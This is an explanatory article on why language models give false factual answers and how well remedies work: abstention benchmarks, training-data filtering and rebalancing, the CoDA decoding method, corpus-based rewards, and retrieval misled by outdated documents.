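A model could avoid many false statements by saying that it doesn't know. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, uses a benchmark to measure whether models do this. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. At launch, all but three models were more likely to give a false answer than a correct one (Artificial Analysis, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). The current version has 3,000 questions and leaves out questions that had become too easy (Artificial Analysis, *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*).

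The firm's "hallucination rate" covers only the questions a model fails to answer correctly:

rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions declined)

In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 51% at maximum effort, down from 92% for its predecessor. The firm's articles from October and November gave these rates for other leading models:

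| Model | Month | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | November 2026 | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | October 2026 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | October 2026 | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 4% |

Leading models differ greatly in how readily they guess. The effort setting also matters. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists a rate of 4% for Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort.

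A model can have a low rate without knowing much. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate on that page, at 8%. A model with a high rate can still give mostly correct answers. Claude Fable 5.2 has the best accuracy, 79%, and the best net score, 67. If the net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, the model answers about 12% of all questions wrongly, which is more than half of the 21% it doesn't get right. A model with 40% accuracy and a rate of 10% would answer only 6% of all questions wrongly, but it would also answer far fewer correctly.

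### Why abstention may miss shortcut errors

To decline the right questions, a model needs some signal that separates questions it can answer correctly from those it can't. A shortcut can remove that signal. Wang and colleagues found that strong surname correlations made refusal training less effective. A familiar name can also suppress refusal, as it did when Claude 3.5 Haiku credited Andrej Karpathy with a paper he didn't write.

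In many of the errors on Scientist QA, the models chose the wrong person even though they could answer both check questions. Training a model to decline when it lacks a fact may do little to prevent these errors, because the model has the fact but doesn't use it.

The Artificial Analysis figures don't separate shortcut errors from scattered guesses, so they don't show how much this matters. A model could reduce its rate by declining questions about obscure birthdays while still naming well-known founders as chief executives. Researchers could look for this by grouping wrong answers according to how often each appears with the subject in an open corpus, then comparing the groups before and after abstention training.

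Hu and colleagues propose that a system could instead ask a model about the deciding facts separately and abstain if those replies contradict its final answer. They haven't tested this, but their results suggest that it could catch at least 61% of the errors Claude Sonnet 4.6 made with low reasoning, because the model answered both check questions correctly in that share of them. However, the check questions came from people who already knew which fact decided each case, and a deployed system would have to work that out. It would also withhold correct final answers when a check answer was wrong.

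Refusals can also reduce the number of correct answers. Fan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Math and Code*, adapted KnowRL, a training method that rewards appropriate refusals, to four small models. Every model's average accuracy on five tests fell. Qwen3-4B's fell from 28.6% to 20.8%, and training it for longer produced more refusals without improving its accuracy. The tests gave no credit for declining to answer, so the scores reflect the drawback of refusing but not the benefit of avoiding false answers.

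### Changing the training text

**Filtering** out false text should help, since models in Churina and colleagues' experiment repeated falsehoods less often when fewer of the training passages were false. But a real filter would have to recognize the false passages, and most filters score a document's style or general quality instead.

Even a perfect filter would leave the Voss error in place, because overshadowing and surname shortcuts don't depend on false text.

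**Removing duplicates** could weaken the influence of a widely copied rumor about Reyes or profile of Voss, but not that of reworded versions. There is little direct evidence that deduplication reduces factual errors. Other researchers have tried a related method, pruning highly similar text, against shortcuts, but Wang and colleagues say it helps only in particular settings and its performance under strong correlations is unclear. Deduplication can also make a model's knowledge more out of date, as it did for the Pythia models.

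**Rebalancing** reduces the gap between a common association and a rare one. Tong and colleagues' experiment with invented people also included a halfway level of exposure, which shows how much partial rebalancing might help:

| Model | Most unequal | Halfway | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.232 | 0.131 | 0.028 |
| Llama-3.2 | 0.064 | 0.014 | 0.002 |
| Ministral-3 | 0.564 | 0.095 | 0.013 |

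Rebalancing the data halfway removed about half of the shift for Qwen2.5 and more than 80% for the other two models, so partial rebalancing may be worthwhile. But the researchers had only 50 pairs of people and knew which association to balance. A web corpus has far more pairs of names, and deleting pages about Voss would also delete true information about who founded Corvane. The balanced set in Sagawa and colleagues' image experiment worked well but kept only 3.4% of the photos. Adding pages about Osei would avoid that loss, but someone would first have to notice that he was underrepresented.

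Rebalancing would also remove useful knowledge when a correlation is informative, as with the Tarrows of Millhaven.

**Dating the training text** would let a model learn when each claim was true. Articles about Marta Lindqvist would then support "chief executive from 2006 to 2023" instead of competing directly with newer pages about Osei. Adding a date to the question fixed most of the conflicts that Hossain and colleagues identified, but this is indirect evidence and doesn't show how much dating every training page would help. Publication dates also don't show when a claim will stop being true, so the date on a 2019 article wouldn't show that Lindqvist would leave in 2023.

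### Subtracting the popular answer

Zhang and colleagues developed a method called CoDA that changes how a model chooses its answer, without further training. It looks for words in the question that a more popular fact may have overshadowed, then favors answers that depend on those words.

The software masks part of the question and compares the probabilities of possible next tokens with and without it. For Corvane, it might mask "chief executive". If each name were one token, the invented probabilities could look like this:

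| Possible answer | Full question | "Chief executive" masked | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanna Voss | 0.50 | 0.60 | −0.18 |
| Daniel Osei | 0.30 | 0.05 | 1.79 |

The score is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second. Voss is the more likely answer to the full question, but she is even more likely without the words "chief executive", so her score is negative. Osei is much more likely with those words than without them, so Osei scores higher and becomes the answer.

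A ratio alone could favor absurd answers. A name that rose from 0.00001 to 0.001 would score 4.61 and outrank Osei. CoDA therefore considers only tokens with at least 1% of the top token's probability, which is 0.005 here. It has a separate rule for tokens that pass this threshold only when the masked words are present.

CoDA raised accuracy substantially in tests on two older models, Llama-2-7B-chat and Mistral-7B:

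| Test | Llama, ordinary answer | Llama, CoDA | Mistral, ordinary answer | Mistral, CoDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial overshadowing | 20.8% | 46.8% | 21.6% | 49.5% |
| When an event happened | 41.4% | 65.0% | 39.5% | 61.2% |
| NQ-Swap | 8.5% | 26.8% | 12.6% | 27.7% |

The largest gain was 27.9 points, but the models still got about half of the artificial questions wrong. The method also helped less as the popular fact became more dominant or the shared wording became longer, which is when overshadowing is worst.

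The first two tests are the most relevant to errors learned in training. NQ-Swap replaces names in a passage and scores a model higher for following the altered text over what it learned in training. This skill is useful for reading, but it could make a model more likely to accept a false or outdated document.

For comparison, Zhang and colleagues tried a method that samples several answers and keeps the most consistent one. Accuracy on the artificial questions fell to 16.4% for Llama and 20.8% for Mistral. They suggest that voting reinforced the popular answer, the same problem that causes detectors based on disagreement to fail.

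CoDA also depends on the model having learned something about the right answer. If the model had learned nothing about Osei, masking "chief executive" might make it more likely to name a well-known executive from another company.

### Rewarding sentences that match a corpus

Frequent associations are often true, so developers can also use them to train models. Fan and colleagues do this with CorVer, which rewards individual sentences during reinforcement learning, a stage of training that makes highly rewarded outputs more likely.

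The model writes 16 responses to each training question, including its reasoning. A small extractor finds a subject and an object in each sentence, and software counts how often their words occur near each other in Wikipedia:

| Co-occurrences | Reward for the sentence |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.2 |
| 1–4 | −0.1 |
| 5–19 | 0 |
| 20 or more | +0.1 |

A separate reward depends on whether the final answer matches the known one. The model uses neither the extractor nor the counts after training.

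CorVer improved all six models on all five tests, with average gains of 4.6 to 11.3 percentage points per model. For Llama-3.2-3B, average accuracy rose from 30.3% to 37.7%. Training the same model with only the rewards for correct answers and proper formatting raised it to about 32.6%, so the corpus counts account for most of the improvement.

Co-occurrence counts are a rough guide to truth. In a hand check of 700 sentences, 81% of those with at least 20 co-occurrences were correct, compared with 24% of those with none. The method would therefore reward many false sentences and penalize some true ones about obscure facts.

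The software also discards the relationship between the two names, which is a bigger weakness for shortcut errors. "Hanna Voss founded Corvane" and "Hanna Voss is the chief executive of Corvane" would get the same reward. Only the separate reward for the final answer could correct the second sentence, and only if a training question covered it.

The results show some signs of this. Llama-3.1-8B made some new errors because familiar background knowledge drew it away from the fact in the question. The average gain was 12.3 points on the quarter of questions with the most popular subjects and 7.0 points on the quarter with the least popular. Answers about obscure subjects still improved, perhaps because the penalties discouraged invented connections, but the gap between popular and obscure subjects grew. Fan and colleagues didn't test whether the remaining wrong answers often appear alongside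 the subject in text.

### Retrieval and outdated documents

Retrieval gives a model documents, usually from a search, before it answers. It can supply facts that the model never learned or failed to recall. Putting both scientists' profiles in the prompt nearly eliminated errors on Scientist QA. Pesaranghader and Li recommend retrieval over retraining for outdated knowledge. For example, a model with a December 2024 cutoff could use a current page to answer that Ines Calder took over Corvane in June 2025.

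But a search can also return a page from 2019 that names Lindqvist. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, tested how outdated documents affect models' answers. They collected 317 changes in medicine, law, software and platform policies, each with an old and a new official source. They counted a failure only if a model answered correctly without a document and wrongly with the old one.

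| What the model received | Correct answers overturned, Llama | Correct answers overturned, Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated document, no instruction | 30% | 37% |
| Outdated document, instruction to follow it | 66% | 75% |

The first row is better evidence of a fault in the models. In the second, the models were instructed to follow the document if it conflicted with what they had learned in training, so their "wrong" answers came partly from following the instruction. Still, developers who tell a chatbot to rely on its search results may be giving it a similar instruction.

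Knowing the right answer offered limited protection, even to a much stronger model. GPT-5.5 abandoned 74 of its 83 correct answers about medicine when given a single outdated document. Good documents usually helped, though. In matched tests, four open models followed up-to-date evidence in 97% to 100% of cases.

Ahmed and colleagues tested whether models use dates by giving them the same old document with two different dates in the prompt, one when the document's advice still applied and one after the advice had changed. Changing only the date had little effect. When the prompt also stated when the advice stopped applying, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen switched to the new answer in all 50 cases. The 70-billion-parameter Llama did so in 47 cases when a sentence gave the end date and in all 50 when a table did. Smaller models improved less.

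For Corvane, this suggests that the phrase "chief executive until 2023" would help much more than an article's publication date. Few web pages include such an end date, because their writers didn't know when the information would become outdated.

Ahmed and colleagues also ranked search results partly by date to try to keep old documents from reaching the model. Each set of results had one current document and two outdated ones. With the new ranking, the share of correct answers overturned fell by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points. The ranking helped little when dates were missing, and wrong dates could put outdated documents first. Even accurate dates are an imperfect guide, since a new page can repeat an old claim and some old pages are still correct.

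Retrieval is similarly vulnerable to false text. A search for Corvane could return the directory entry that names Reyes, and the model might base its answer on it. Systems that search would still need to compare sources, especially when a document contradicts an answer the model gives consistently from memory.

### Matching remedies to causes

CorVer doesn't appear in the table below because its tests measured overall accuracy, not which kind of false association it reduced. The evidence for the other remedies comes mostly from controlled experiments and small models:

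| Route to the wrong answer | Remedies with evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| False text (Reyes) | A lower share of false text in training | Filters can't reliably recognize polished false claims |
| | Comparison with reliable documents | A search may return the same false claim |
| Text that was once true (Lindqvist) | A date in the question, if the model has learned the newer fact | A date can't supply a fact from after the cutoff |
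| | Current documents, preferably with the period in which each claim applies | Outdated documents can overturn correct answers |
| True but skewed text (Voss) | More equal exposure in training | Developers must know which associations to balance |
| | CoDA | It works less well when the popular fact is very dominant |
| | Keyword removal, to detect errors | It needs internal access and an alternative answer |
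| | Documents that state the deciding fact | The system must find the right documents |
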